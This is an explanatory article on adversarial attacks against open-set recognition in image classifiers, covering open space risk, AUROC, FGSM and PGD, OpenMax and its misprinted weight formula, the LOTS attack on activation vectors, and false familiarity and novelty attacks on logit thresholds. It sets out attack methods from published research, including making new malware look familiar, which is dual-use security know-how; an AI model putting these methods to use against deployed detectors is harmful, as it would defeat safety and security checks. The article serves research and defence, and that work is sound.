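# Adversarial attacks on open-set recognition and the defences against them

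## What is open-set recognition, and what would it mean to attack it?

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. Most image classifiers do only the sorting. A typical one is trained on labelled examples from, say, ten classes (the known classes) and learns to compute a raw score, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the answer. This is a closed-set classifier, which rests on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the ten classes.

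That assumption fails outside the laboratory, where a classifier can meet an unknown class, one absent from its training data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that is shown a fox. Its outputs for "dog" and "cat" still add up to 1, so it has to label the fox as one or the other. An operator could read an even split as doubt, but the network can also give one label high confidence. The 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* distinguishes the two conditions: "Uncertain is not unknown". *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces such high confidence to training. The network learns only to tell the known classes apart and nothing restrains its confidence on other inputs, so an unknown class with features like those of a known one can score high.

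*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013), the paper that first formalised the task, explains the failure geometrically. It considers a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary gets the label "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so a raccoon that falls on that side is labelled a dog. Such classifiers commonly treat distance from the boundary as confidence. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) points out that an unknown input far from the boundary is therefore mislabelled with high confidence. An open-set classifier must be able to answer "unknown" instead of always returning the most likely known class.

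### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how badly a classifier over-reaches. Let $f(x)=1$ wherever the classifier recognises the class of interest and $f(x)=0$ elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space that gets the positive label, meaning the part of the accepted region that lies far from known data, and let $S_O$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and all the positive training examples. The open space risk is then

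$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

This is the fraction of the accepted volume that lies far from any training data. If "dog" covers ten units of volume and nine of them are far from any training example of a dog, the risk is 0.9. For the flat boundary above, the ratio approaches 1 as the ball grows, because the part near the training data stays the same size while the rest expands without limit. With several known classes, the numerator includes the open space assigned to any of them, as *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes.

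A classifier that rejected nearly everything would have very little open space risk and be useless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as a compromise, the search for the $f$ that minimises

$$R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much that error counts. They offer the ratio as one possible definition among several, and somebody still has to decide where "far" begins.

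A more serious limit of open space risk is that it measures volume, while an attacker needs only one accepted point within reach. It also excludes the accepted region close to the training data, where an attacker would most like to place a disguised unknown input. A proof that open space risk is bounded, such as the one for OpenMax, the first deep-learning method for open-set recognition, therefore does not prove that a method resists attack.

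### The neighbouring task

Out-of-distribution detection is broader than open-set recognition because it flags inputs that differ from the training distribution for any reason. Tamang and colleagues separate covariate shift, where the input looks different but the right label stays the same (a dog in a raincoat against a dark background), from semantic shift, where the class itself is new (the fox). An open-set system should reject the fox and still call the dog a dog, while an out-of-distribution detector may reasonably flag both. The detector also doesn't have to tell the known classes apart, whereas the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) includes accurate classification of known classes in its definition of open-set recognition. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) note in *Open-Set Recognition* that researchers on out-of-distribution detection may also train on extra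 data that stand in for strange inputs, which the controlled open-set setting forbids.

In practice, methods for open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection overlap considerably. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran leading methods from each field on the other field's tests and found a strong correlation between the results. Evidence from out-of-distribution detection is therefore useful when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown classes, but a correlation on ordinary images does not establish that the same attack would work on two methods.

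### The usual test

Researchers can't collect examples of everything outside a training set, so they create unknown classes by withholding some of the classes they have from training. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, has ten classes. Vaze and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training on six of them, testing on all ten, and averaging the results over five different splits. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) does the same with other datasets, including TinyImageNet, which it splits into 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones.

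Researchers then report two numbers. Closed-set accuracy is the share of known-class test images that get the right label, with rejection left out. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the rejection. For each image the system computes a familiarity score $S(x)$, commonly the largest softmax probability or the largest logit, and in use it would reject any image whose score fell below a threshold. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by asking only about order. It is the probability that a random known-class image $x_k$ scores higher than a random unknown-class image $x_u$:

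$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(S(x_k)>S(x_u)\big)$$

with a tie counting as half. Suppose three known images score 9, 7 and 4, and two unknown ones score 5 and 2. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order (only 4 against 5 is wrong), which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that unknown images tend to look more familiar than known ones, a result that an attacker may well be able to produce.

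AUROC makes methods easy to compare, but an operator cannot use it to tell how many unknown images will get through at the threshold in use. Vaze and colleagues used it to compare methods on images that nobody had tampered with, and found that better classifiers are generally also better at rejecting unknown classes. Across three methods on the standard datasets, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On the much larger ImageNet, with a wide range of network designs, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not.

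### Perturbations and how to compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ that somebody adds to an input $x$ on purpose to make a model err. The usual constraint is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where the norm picks out the largest change to any single pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also describe budgets on the overall Euclidean distance and on the number of altered pixels, and they caution that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

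Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a network's label for a photograph of a panda with a budget of only $\varepsilon=0.007$, the smallest step in an 8-bit image on the network's input scale. They explain that small changes add up across many pixel values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of 0.007 raises the score by more than a thousand times the average magnitude of a weight. Deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work.

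The trick is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which training reduces. The gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel value by the full budget in one step.

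A single step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The operation $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ brings any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original image back within that budget, and the attack usually starts from a random point within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several example images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence concerned the ordinary classification loss. An attacker who wants to defeat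 rejection can replace $L$ with a familiarity score, and whether PGD is as reliable there has to be tested separately.

The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that succeeds, by minimising its size plus a weighted penalty for failing to produce the output the attacker wants.

### What the attacker knows

The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The budget limits capability. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and anything else needed, so can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes two ways to attack without them. The attacker can train a substitute model and hope that perturbations computed on it also fool the target, or can query the target and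 adjust to its replies.

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works; this is the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Tests described as white-box are not always adaptive. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) complain that many papers claim white-box security only against an attacker who is completely unaware of the defence. Such an attacker is very weak, since even a black-box attacker may know that a defence is there. Adaptive tests by a defence's own designers can also miss its weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests.

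The best-known defence builds the attack into training. Adversarial training seeks the parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization finds the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network against it. In practice, the engineer uses FGSM or PGD to perturb each batch of training images against the current network, then trains on the perturbed images with their original labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network this way with FGSM, its error on FGSM-perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack.

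### The errors an attacker can cause

An attacker can make a closed-set classifier fail in only one way, by getting it to assign a wrong known label, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. An open-set classifier can also reject inputs as unknown, which gives the attacker two more kinds of error to aim for. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from ordinary misclassification, and *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) names them.

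In a false familiarity attack, the perturbation makes an input from an unknown class look known, so the system accepts it. The obvious target is the detection of previously unseen malware, which Karunanayake and colleagues give as a reason for wanting open-set systems. If a malware writer can make small edits to a new strain that leave it working but give it the profile of a familiar, harmless program, it will get past security software before anyone has catalogued it.

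A false novelty attack makes an input from a known class look unknown, so the system rejects it. The harm depends on what the system does after rejecting an input. Karunanayake and colleagues want a self-driving car to alert the driver and hand over control when it meets unfamiliar objects. An attacker who could make an ordinary road sign look unfamiliar to such a car could force handovers at will on a busy road, until the driver learned to ignore the alert or switched it off.

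The two attacks may differ in difficulty. Dietterich and Guyer, quoted by Enevoldsen and colleagues, predicted that making an unknown image pass as known would be very easy, since the attacker only has to raise the logit of any one class. They were less sure about making a known image look unknown, which may require lowering many logits at once.

Most work on adversarial defences measures only confusion between known classes, typically as closed-set accuracy on perturbed images. This accuracy can stay perfect even when the system no longer rejects the right images. Suppose a system rejects any image whose largest logit is below 6. An image of a cat produces logits of 9 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", and an attack lowers the 9 to 5. The closed-set test still counts the image as correct because "cat" is the top class, but the system would reject it. Now suppose an image of a fox,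 which is not a known class, produces logits of 4, 3 and 2. The system correctly rejects it, but an attack that raises the 4 to 8 makes the system accept the fox as a cat. The closed-set test misses this error because it includes only images of known classes.

A defence that kept all the logits nearly unchanged under attack would protect against all of these errors, while one that only kept the right logit on top would protect just the label. Closed-set accuracy cannot distinguish the two, and the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found does not help, because they measured it on clean images. Standard adversarial training has a similar limitation, because every $y$ in the formula is a known class. The network never trains on a perturbed fox, and it learns to resist only attacks that increase the loss for naming the wrong class.

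## Does OpenMax, the first deep open-set method, resist attack?

The system in the fox example used only the largest logit, so an attacker could get the fox accepted by raising that one number. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), compares all the logits with the usual pattern for a class. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks, whales and large fish, and very low ones for birds and baseballs. If an image scores high for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern, OpenMax shifts some of the score to an extra output, "unknown".

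### How OpenMax computes the probability of "unknown"

OpenMax needs no retraining. An engineer takes a finished network and replaces only the softmax function at its end, after two steps of preparation.

The first step is to run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. Each image's logits, one per known class, form its activation vector. The mean activation vector $\mu_j$ is the average of these vectors over the retained images of class $j$, and it represents the whole class as a single point.

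The second step is to measure how far each retained image lies from the mean of its class, and to fit a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest for each class. The Weibull is a standard curve for extreme values, and here it describes how far from the mean a genuine member of the class can lie. Each class gets its own curve because some classes are more spread out than others. The cumulative form of the curve is

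$$F_j(d)=1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

for distances $d$ above $\tau_j$, and 0 below. The constants $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$ set where the curve starts, how wide it is and what shape it has. $F_j(d)$ climbs from 0 near the mean towards 1 far away, and OpenMax treats it as the probability that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$.

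When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them (10 out of 1,000 in the experiments). The class at rank $i$, with logit $v_i$ and distance $d_i$ between the image and the class mean, gets the weight

$$w_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

and its logit becomes $w_iv_i$. Whatever the known classes lose goes to "unknown", whose logit is

$$v_0=\sum_i v_i\,(1-w_i)$$

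Softmax then turns the revised logits, including $v_0$, into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the largest probability is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold because an unfamiliar kind of shark can produce a weak version of a familiar pattern, which is too close to the mean to detect by distance.

### A worked example, and a misprint

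Suppose a network knows three classes, "cat", "dog" and "horse", and OpenMax revises all three, so that the fractions $(\alpha-i)/\alpha$ are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean activation vector is (9, 5, 1) for cats and (5, 9, 1) for dogs. Both classes have $\tau=0$, $\lambda=4$ and $\kappa=2$.

An ordinary photograph of a cat produces the logits (8, 5, 1). It lies at a distance of 1 from the cat mean, where $F$ is 0.06, so the "cat" logit falls by 4%, from 8 to 7.68. It lies at a distance of 5 from the dog mean, where $F$ is 0.79, so the "dog" logit falls by a third of 79%, from 5 to 3.68. The two losses, 0.32 and 1.32, add up to a logit of 1.64 for "unknown". After softmax, "cat" has a probability of 98%.

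A meaningless pattern designed to raise only the "cat" logit might produce logits of (12, 0, 0). Softmax alone would label it a cat with more than 99.99% probability. But the pattern lies 5.9 from the cat mean, because a real cat would also have raised the logit for "dog". At that distance $F$ is 0.89, and OpenMax moves 59% of the "cat" logit to "unknown". This leaves "cat" with 4.90 and gives "unknown" 7.10, so OpenMax assigns "unknown" a probability of 90% and rejects the pattern.

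The weight must fall as the distance grows, but it rises in the algorithm that Bendale and Boult printed. Their formula uses $\exp[-(\cdot)^{\kappa}]$ in place of $F$, omitting the "1 −" in front. This reverses the results in the example, so OpenMax classifies the ordinary cat as "unknown" with 63% probability and the meaningless pattern as a cat with near certainty.

The text around the algorithm describes the term as the Weibull cumulative probability of the distance, so the intention is clear. The proof that OpenMax bounds open space risk contains a related slip, in which $1-w$ falls with distance. But $1-w$ is the share that goes to "unknown", which should rise with distance. Bendale and Boult discuss the algorithm's settings in their supplement but do not correct the formula.

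Other papers have copied the misprinted formula, including Mahdavi and Carvalho's survey and *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2020), which uses OpenMax as the rejection layer of a network trained to resist noise. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2019) gives the weight correctly in terms of the cumulative distribution but writes that distribution out wrongly on the next line. The experiments may not have used the misprinted formula. Hassen and Chan's *OpenNet*, the code for a 2020 paper on open-set recognition, includes a working OpenMax in which the weight falls with distance. But anyone who programs OpenMax from the printed formula will get a detector that gives more weight to outliers.

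### What the 2016 paper tested and what it predicted

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network with 1,000 known classes from ImageNet. Their test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from about 360 unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. A person would not recognise a fooling image as anything in particular, but a network labels it with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It handled 9,847 more correctly than the unmodified network, which cannot reject anything.

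OpenMax did best on the fooling images. Softmax labelled one of them a baseball with a probability of 1.0, and OpenMax cut this to 0.00. Images from unknown classes were harder when they resembled a known class. OpenMax accepted a subway train as a streetcar with more confidence than softmax (0.64 against 0.52). It also wrongly rejected a photograph of a gyromitra mushroom, a known class, that softmax had labelled correctly with a probability of 0.9991.

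OpenMax's success against fooling images is weak evidence that it resists attack. Other researchers had made those images earlier to deceive networks that end in softmax. They had not tried to give the images a normal pattern of logits, because nothing checked the pattern at the time.

Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their experiments, arguing that the outcome would depend on which images they chose to generate. OpenMax would accept a hammerhead image altered to be classified as a great white shark, since the two classes have similar mean vectors, but would probably reject one altered to be classified as a baseball. According to Mahdavi and Carvalho, this dependence on the target class is why most studies of open-set recognition leave out adversarial examples.

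Bendale and Boult nevertheless predicted that OpenMax would generally reject adversarial images. They reasoned that an attacker must raise the score of one class while keeping the scores of the other 999 in the right relation to it, which should greatly reduce the number of images that work. This argument is sensible if the attacker doesn't know about OpenMax, but an attacker who does can try to produce the required scores directly.

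The OpenMax paper shows one adversarial image, a hammerhead shark with nearly invisible changes that made the network label it a scuba diver. Softmax gave "scuba diver" a probability of 0.32. OpenMax rejected the image, giving "unknown" a probability of 0.49. Rejection is safer than a confident wrong label, but the system still failed to recognise a known class, which is the result a false novelty attack is designed to produce.

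Bendale and Boult then blurred the rejected image slightly, and OpenMax accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. They suggested that operators could blur or smooth rejected inputs in general to remove small noise that might have caused the error. Later detect-and-purify defences also flag a suspicious input, clean it and classify it again. Bendale and Boult's evidence in 2016 was a single photograph, and they did not measure how often blurring restores the right label or how often it causes the system to accept an image from an unknown class.

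### An attack aimed at the activation vector

A year later Boult helped to break the method. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, introduced an attack called LOTS, short for logits optimized targeting system. FGSM and PGD, in their usual form, change an image so as to raise the classification loss. LOTS changes it so that its activation vector moves towards a target vector $t$ of the attacker's choosing. With $f(x)$ for the activation vector of image $x$, the loss is half the squared distance to the target:

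$$L(x,t)=\tfrac12\,\|t-f(x)\|^2$$

The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, scales it so that the largest change to any pixel value is 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and takes a step that reduces the loss. The attacker then runs the altered image through the network and computes a new gradient from the new activation vector. LOTS keeps fractional pixel values between steps so that small changes can accumulate, and rounds them to whole numbers to produce the adversarial image.

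LOTS stops as soon as the system assigns the rounded image to the target class, however low the probability. If this has not happened after 500 steps, the attempt fails. The attack has no perturbation budget, but stopping early keeps the changes small. Rozsa and colleagues afterwards measured how visible the changes were.

The attack needs white-box access because it computes gradients from the logits back through the network to the pixels. It does not need a gradient through OpenMax, which the attacker uses only to check whether the latest image has succeeded. The attacker can also target any layer, and so can use the same method against face recognition systems, which compare internal network features instead of logits.

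### Two targets and two different results

Rozsa and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet, a network trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, once with its ordinary softmax output and once with OpenMax instead. They used 12 images. Eight were photographs of known classes, such as a bee, a marmot and a submarine, which both versions classified correctly. The other four were two regular patterns from earlier work on fooling images and two images of random noise, all of which OpenMax correctly rejected before the attack. They tried to get each image classified as every other known class in turn, with 999 targets for a photograph and up to 1,000 for a pattern or noise image. This made almost 12,000 attempts for each combination of system and target vector.

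They compared two kinds of target vector. The first was artificial, with 100 for the class the attacker wanted and −100 for every other class. Softmax gives the wanted class a probability of essentially 1 for such a vector, so this resembles an ordinary attack on a closed-set classifier. The second was the mean activation vector of the wanted class, which OpenMax stores and uses for comparison.

The success rates, given here as the range across the images in each group, were as follows.

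| Starting images | Softmax, artificial target | Softmax, class mean | OpenMax, artificial target | OpenMax, class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 photographs of known classes | 99.3–100% | 96.9–100% | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| 4 patterns and noise images | 99.0–99.9% | 95.0–97.9% | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |

OpenMax provides some protection against the artificial target. The marmot was the hardest photograph to disguise, with the attack succeeding for 64.5% of the other classes, and the wine bottle was the easiest, at 91.0%. When the attacker aims at the class mean instead, OpenMax is about as easy to defeat as softmax.

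The perturbed images were hard to tell from the originals. Rozsa and colleagues measured this with a perceptual similarity score that aligns the two images and then compares their structure, with 1 for a perfect match. For attacks on OpenMax that aimed at the class mean, the average for each photograph was between 0.991 and 0.997. They also compared similarity scores between softmax and OpenMax, pairing attacks with the same starting image and intended class and counting each failed attack as 0. The difference was significant with artificial targets (p < 0.00001) but not with class means (p = 0.741).

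### Why the class mean works so well

OpenMax lowers a class's score in proportion to how unusual the image's distance from the class mean is. At the mean, the distance is 0, so $F$ is 0 and the class keeps its whole logit. In the small example, the artificial target would be (100, −100, −100), and as an image moves towards it, its logits soon stop resembling those of a normal cat. An image that reaches (9, 5, 1) has the typical logits of a cat, including the moderate one for "dog", and OpenMax accepts it as a cat with a probability above 99%.

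Keeping the 999 other scores in proportion was therefore not much of an obstacle. The mean vector lists every score the attacker has to produce, and the attacker has far more pixel values to adjust than logits to match. LOTS also got OpenMax to assign the bee and guitar images to each of the 999 other classes, most of them unlike the starting image, although Bendale and Boult had expected attacks between distant classes to fail.

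The artificial target worked in most attempts, probably because LOTS rarely has to get close to it. The attack starts from a natural image and stops as soon as the wanted class scores highest, which can happen before the logits become unusual enough for OpenMax to reject the image.

Bendale and Boult argued that open space risk should be measured between activation vectors rather than between pixels, and hoped that adversarial images would be outliers in activation space. Images from ordinary attacks may often be outliers there. But the activation vector is a function of the pixels, so an attacker who controls the pixels can move it into the middle of the region that OpenMax accepts, where the bound on open space risk does not apply.

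An attacker may not need the stored means. Rozsa and colleagues conjectured that the average activation vector of several correctly classified images would be about as good a target. They did not test this, but it is plausible because this average estimates the same mean from a smaller sample. The attacker would still need the network to compute the gradients.

### How far the result reaches

Twelve images is a small sample. Thousands of attempts reached nearly every class from these images, but attempts that share a starting image are not independent, so the p-values are weak evidence of how other images would behave. Even so, the success rates for OpenMax with class means are so high, and so close to those for softmax, that a larger sample would be unlikely to reveal much protection from this version of OpenMax on this network.

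Rozsa and colleagues seem to have tested a version of OpenMax that lacked one of its two rejection rules. They took whichever class had the highest probability and did not mention the threshold that Bendale and Boult used to reject uncertain inputs. In one of their examples, OpenMax recognised a stingray with a probability of 92.2%, but after the attack it labelled the image a goldfish with a probability of only 28.9%. A threshold of 0.3 would have rejected that image. However, the probability was low partly because of the attack's stopping rule. An attacker who knew the threshold could continue towards the goldfish mean until the probability rose above it. The experiment does not show how much more visible the changes would then become.

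The eight photographs also don't test whether OpenMax rejects unknown classes, because each showed a known class and the attack changed its label to that of another known class. Closed-set classifiers make this error too. The four patterns and noise images come closer to a false familiarity attack, since OpenMax rejected them before the attack and then accepted them as whichever class the attacker wanted in at least 94.7% of attempts. However, none of them were photographs of real objects from unknown classes. A photograph of a fox might well need a smaller perturbation than random noise does, because it already produces some of the logits of a dog, but the experiments did not include such a case.

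The experiment did not test false novelty attacks either. LOTS accepts any target vector, so an attacker could aim for one far from every class mean. OpenMax rejected the mushroom image even without an attack, which suggests that some known images are already close to the rejection threshold.

Newer methods still build on a normal region for each class. *GHOST* (2025) models the features of each class with a Gaussian distribution and adjusts the logits according to how many standard deviations an image's features lie from the class mean. On unperturbed images, it outperformed earlier methods across several ImageNet networks and four sets of unknown images. The class means are an obvious target for an attack like LOTS, because features that match the mean show no deviation. The 2017 result for GoogLeNet's logits does not establish how small a perturbation would be enough to match them, so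 this would need to be tested on GHOST.

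## How easily can a confidence or logit threshold be fooled?

Many open-set systems are simpler than OpenMax. They use only the network's largest output and reject the image if that output falls below a threshold.

### Two scores and a threshold

The usual scores are the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit score. With $f_y(x)$ for the logit of class $y$, they are

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=\max_y\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},\qquad S_{\mathrm{MLS}}(x)=\max_y f_y(x)$$

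*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a system that identifies which AI image generator made a picture. The system rejects pictures that score below the 5th percentile for known generators, so 95% of pictures from those generators pass. Setting a threshold this way requires no examples of unknown classes, but it doesn't show how many unknown inputs will pass. Even without an attack, the system accepted most pictures from three generators that the researchers had withheld from training (Midjourney 6, DALL·E 3 and Grok-2).

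Softmax confidence and the maximum logit differ when all of an image's logits are low. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (9, 3, 1) and (5, −1, −3) both give the top class a probability of 99.7%. Their maximum logits are 9 and 5, so a maximum-logit threshold of 6 would reject the second image. Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit because unknown classes tend to produce weaker features inside the network, and softmax discards much of that information.

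### Why such simple scores became strong baselines

For years, new open-set methods were compared against the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, and most beat it easily. Vaze and colleagues suspected that much of the improvement came from better training of the underlying classifier. The baseline's published AUROC on TinyImageNet was 0.577. They trained a standard small network for longer, with more random alterations of the training images and with label smoothing, which discourages complete certainty. The baseline's AUROC rose to 0.827, and to 0.830 when they used the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability.

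The two leading specialised methods had published scores of 0.793 and 0.782. When Vaze and colleagues gave the second the same improved training, its score rose to 0.825, and its average over six benchmarks was almost identical to that of the maximum logit. The gap has stayed small on this benchmark. *SphOR* (2025), which trains the network's features specifically for open-set recognition, reports 0.841 against 0.830 for the maximum logit.

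Simple scores don't work on all data. In an electronic-nose study, *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.567 on a withheld class, while a distance computed from the same network's internal features reached 0.971. Among images, the hardest unknown classes are those that resemble a known one. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that such images often pass single-score thresholds with high confidence, and that a stronger network can make the problem worse. An attacker who can choose the unknown input may therefore not need to perturb it.

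### The familiarity hypothesis

Why does the largest logit reveal anything about classes the network has never seen? Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that an unknown image scores low because it lacks familiar features, and not because the network detects anything new in it. Apart from a constant, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum

$$f_k(x)=\sum_j w_{kj}\,z_j(x)$$

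where $z_j$ is the activation of the network's $j$-th feature and $w_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives it. Training produces features that help to tell the known classes apart. A photograph from another class activates fewer of them, so the sum is smaller. In a network with six known CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes activated about 10 features above a level of 1, while images of unknown classes activated about 6.

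Dietterich and Guyer then tested whether the missing features belonged to the objects or to the background. They trained a network on eight classes of photographs with object outlines available, and blurred only the objects. Any feature whose activation changed had to depend on the object, which let them sort the features. They then examined 857 images from unknown classes. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, object features accounted for a drop of about 7.5 from the usual logit of the predicted class. About 6.2 of that drop came from features that normally respond to the object and raise the class's logit. The same kind of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 images.

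The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. It predicts, too, that the maximum logit will outperform the Mahalanobis method, which uses every feature to measure the distance to the nearest class mean. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.883 for the maximum logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis method. In the electronic nose, however, a Mahalanobis distance gave the best result, so the advantage of logits over distances depends on the network and the data. The electronic nose's network summarised each input in only five numbers, which may have left fewer irrelevant features to distort the distance.

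If the hypothesis is right, an attacker can get a fox accepted as a dog by adding some features of a dog, without removing anything that distinguishes the fox. Dietterich and Guyer therefore predicted that raising one logit would be very easy, although they didn't test it. They also warn that a picture containing both a familiar and an unknown object will score high because of the familiar one. Someone with no access to the model might therefore defeat the threshold by putting a familiar object in the frame.

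The increase in logit needed for an unknown image to pass as known can be small. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which forty images of one ImageNet class had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown images assigned to that class with the highest confidence averaged 8.14.

### Four objectives for an attacker

Enevoldsen and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyImageNet, with the usual split of 20 known and 180 unknown classes. They used the weights that Vaze and colleagues had published for VGG32, a small version of the VGG image classifier. Its closed-set accuracy was 84.2%, averaged over five ways of splitting the classes. The attacks used the first split, where the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.83 before any attack. The attacker had white-box access and could choose among four objectives:

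$$L_{\max}=\max_y f_y(x),\qquad L_{2}=\|f(x)\|_2$$

$$L_{\text{log-MSP}}=\log S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x),\qquad L_{\text{sum-exp}}=\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

A false familiarity attack changes the image so as to increase $L_{\max}$, $L_2$ or $L_{\text{log-MSP}}$. A false novelty attack decreases $L_{\max}$, $L_2$ or $L_{\text{sum-exp}}$.

The extra objectives exist because lowering the maximum can require lowering several logits. Suppose an image has logits of 9, 8 and 1. The gradient of $L_{\max}$ depends only on the 9, so a step that cuts it to 5 may leave the 8 untouched and lower the score by only 1. The gradient of $L_{\text{sum-exp}}$ puts 73% of its weight on the 9 and 27% on the 8. $L_2$ weights the logits in proportion to their size, with 50% on the 9, 44% on the 8 and 6% on the 1. But $L_2$ is smallest when every logit is 0, so minimising it doesn't push logits below 0, while $L_{\text{sum-exp}}$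 keeps falling as logits become more negative.

The simplest objective, $L_{\max}$, did better in practice than this reasoning suggests. It gave the lowest AUROC at budgets below 0.1 when Enevoldsen and colleagues applied one-step false novelty attacks to all the images.

They computed the perturbations either in one step with FGSM or over many steps with RPROP, an optimisation method that keeps a separate step size for every pixel value. RPROP lengthens the step while the gradient keeps the same sign and shortens it when the sign changes. Like PGD, the iterated attack stays within the budget.

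### Informed attacks almost reverse the ranking

Enevoldsen and colleagues call an attacker informed if the attacker knows whether each image belongs to a known or an unknown class. An informed attacker applies false familiarity attacks only to unknown images and false novelty attacks only to known ones, while an uninformed attacker applies the same kind of attack to every image. Both have full access to the model. The informed attacker is usually more realistic, since a malware writer, for example, knows when a strain is new.

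The informed attacks gave these results, with $L_{\max}$ as the objective for false familiarity and $L_2$ for false novelty.

| Attack | Steps | Budget $\varepsilon$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.83 |
| False familiarity, on unknown images | One | 0.07 | 0.12 |
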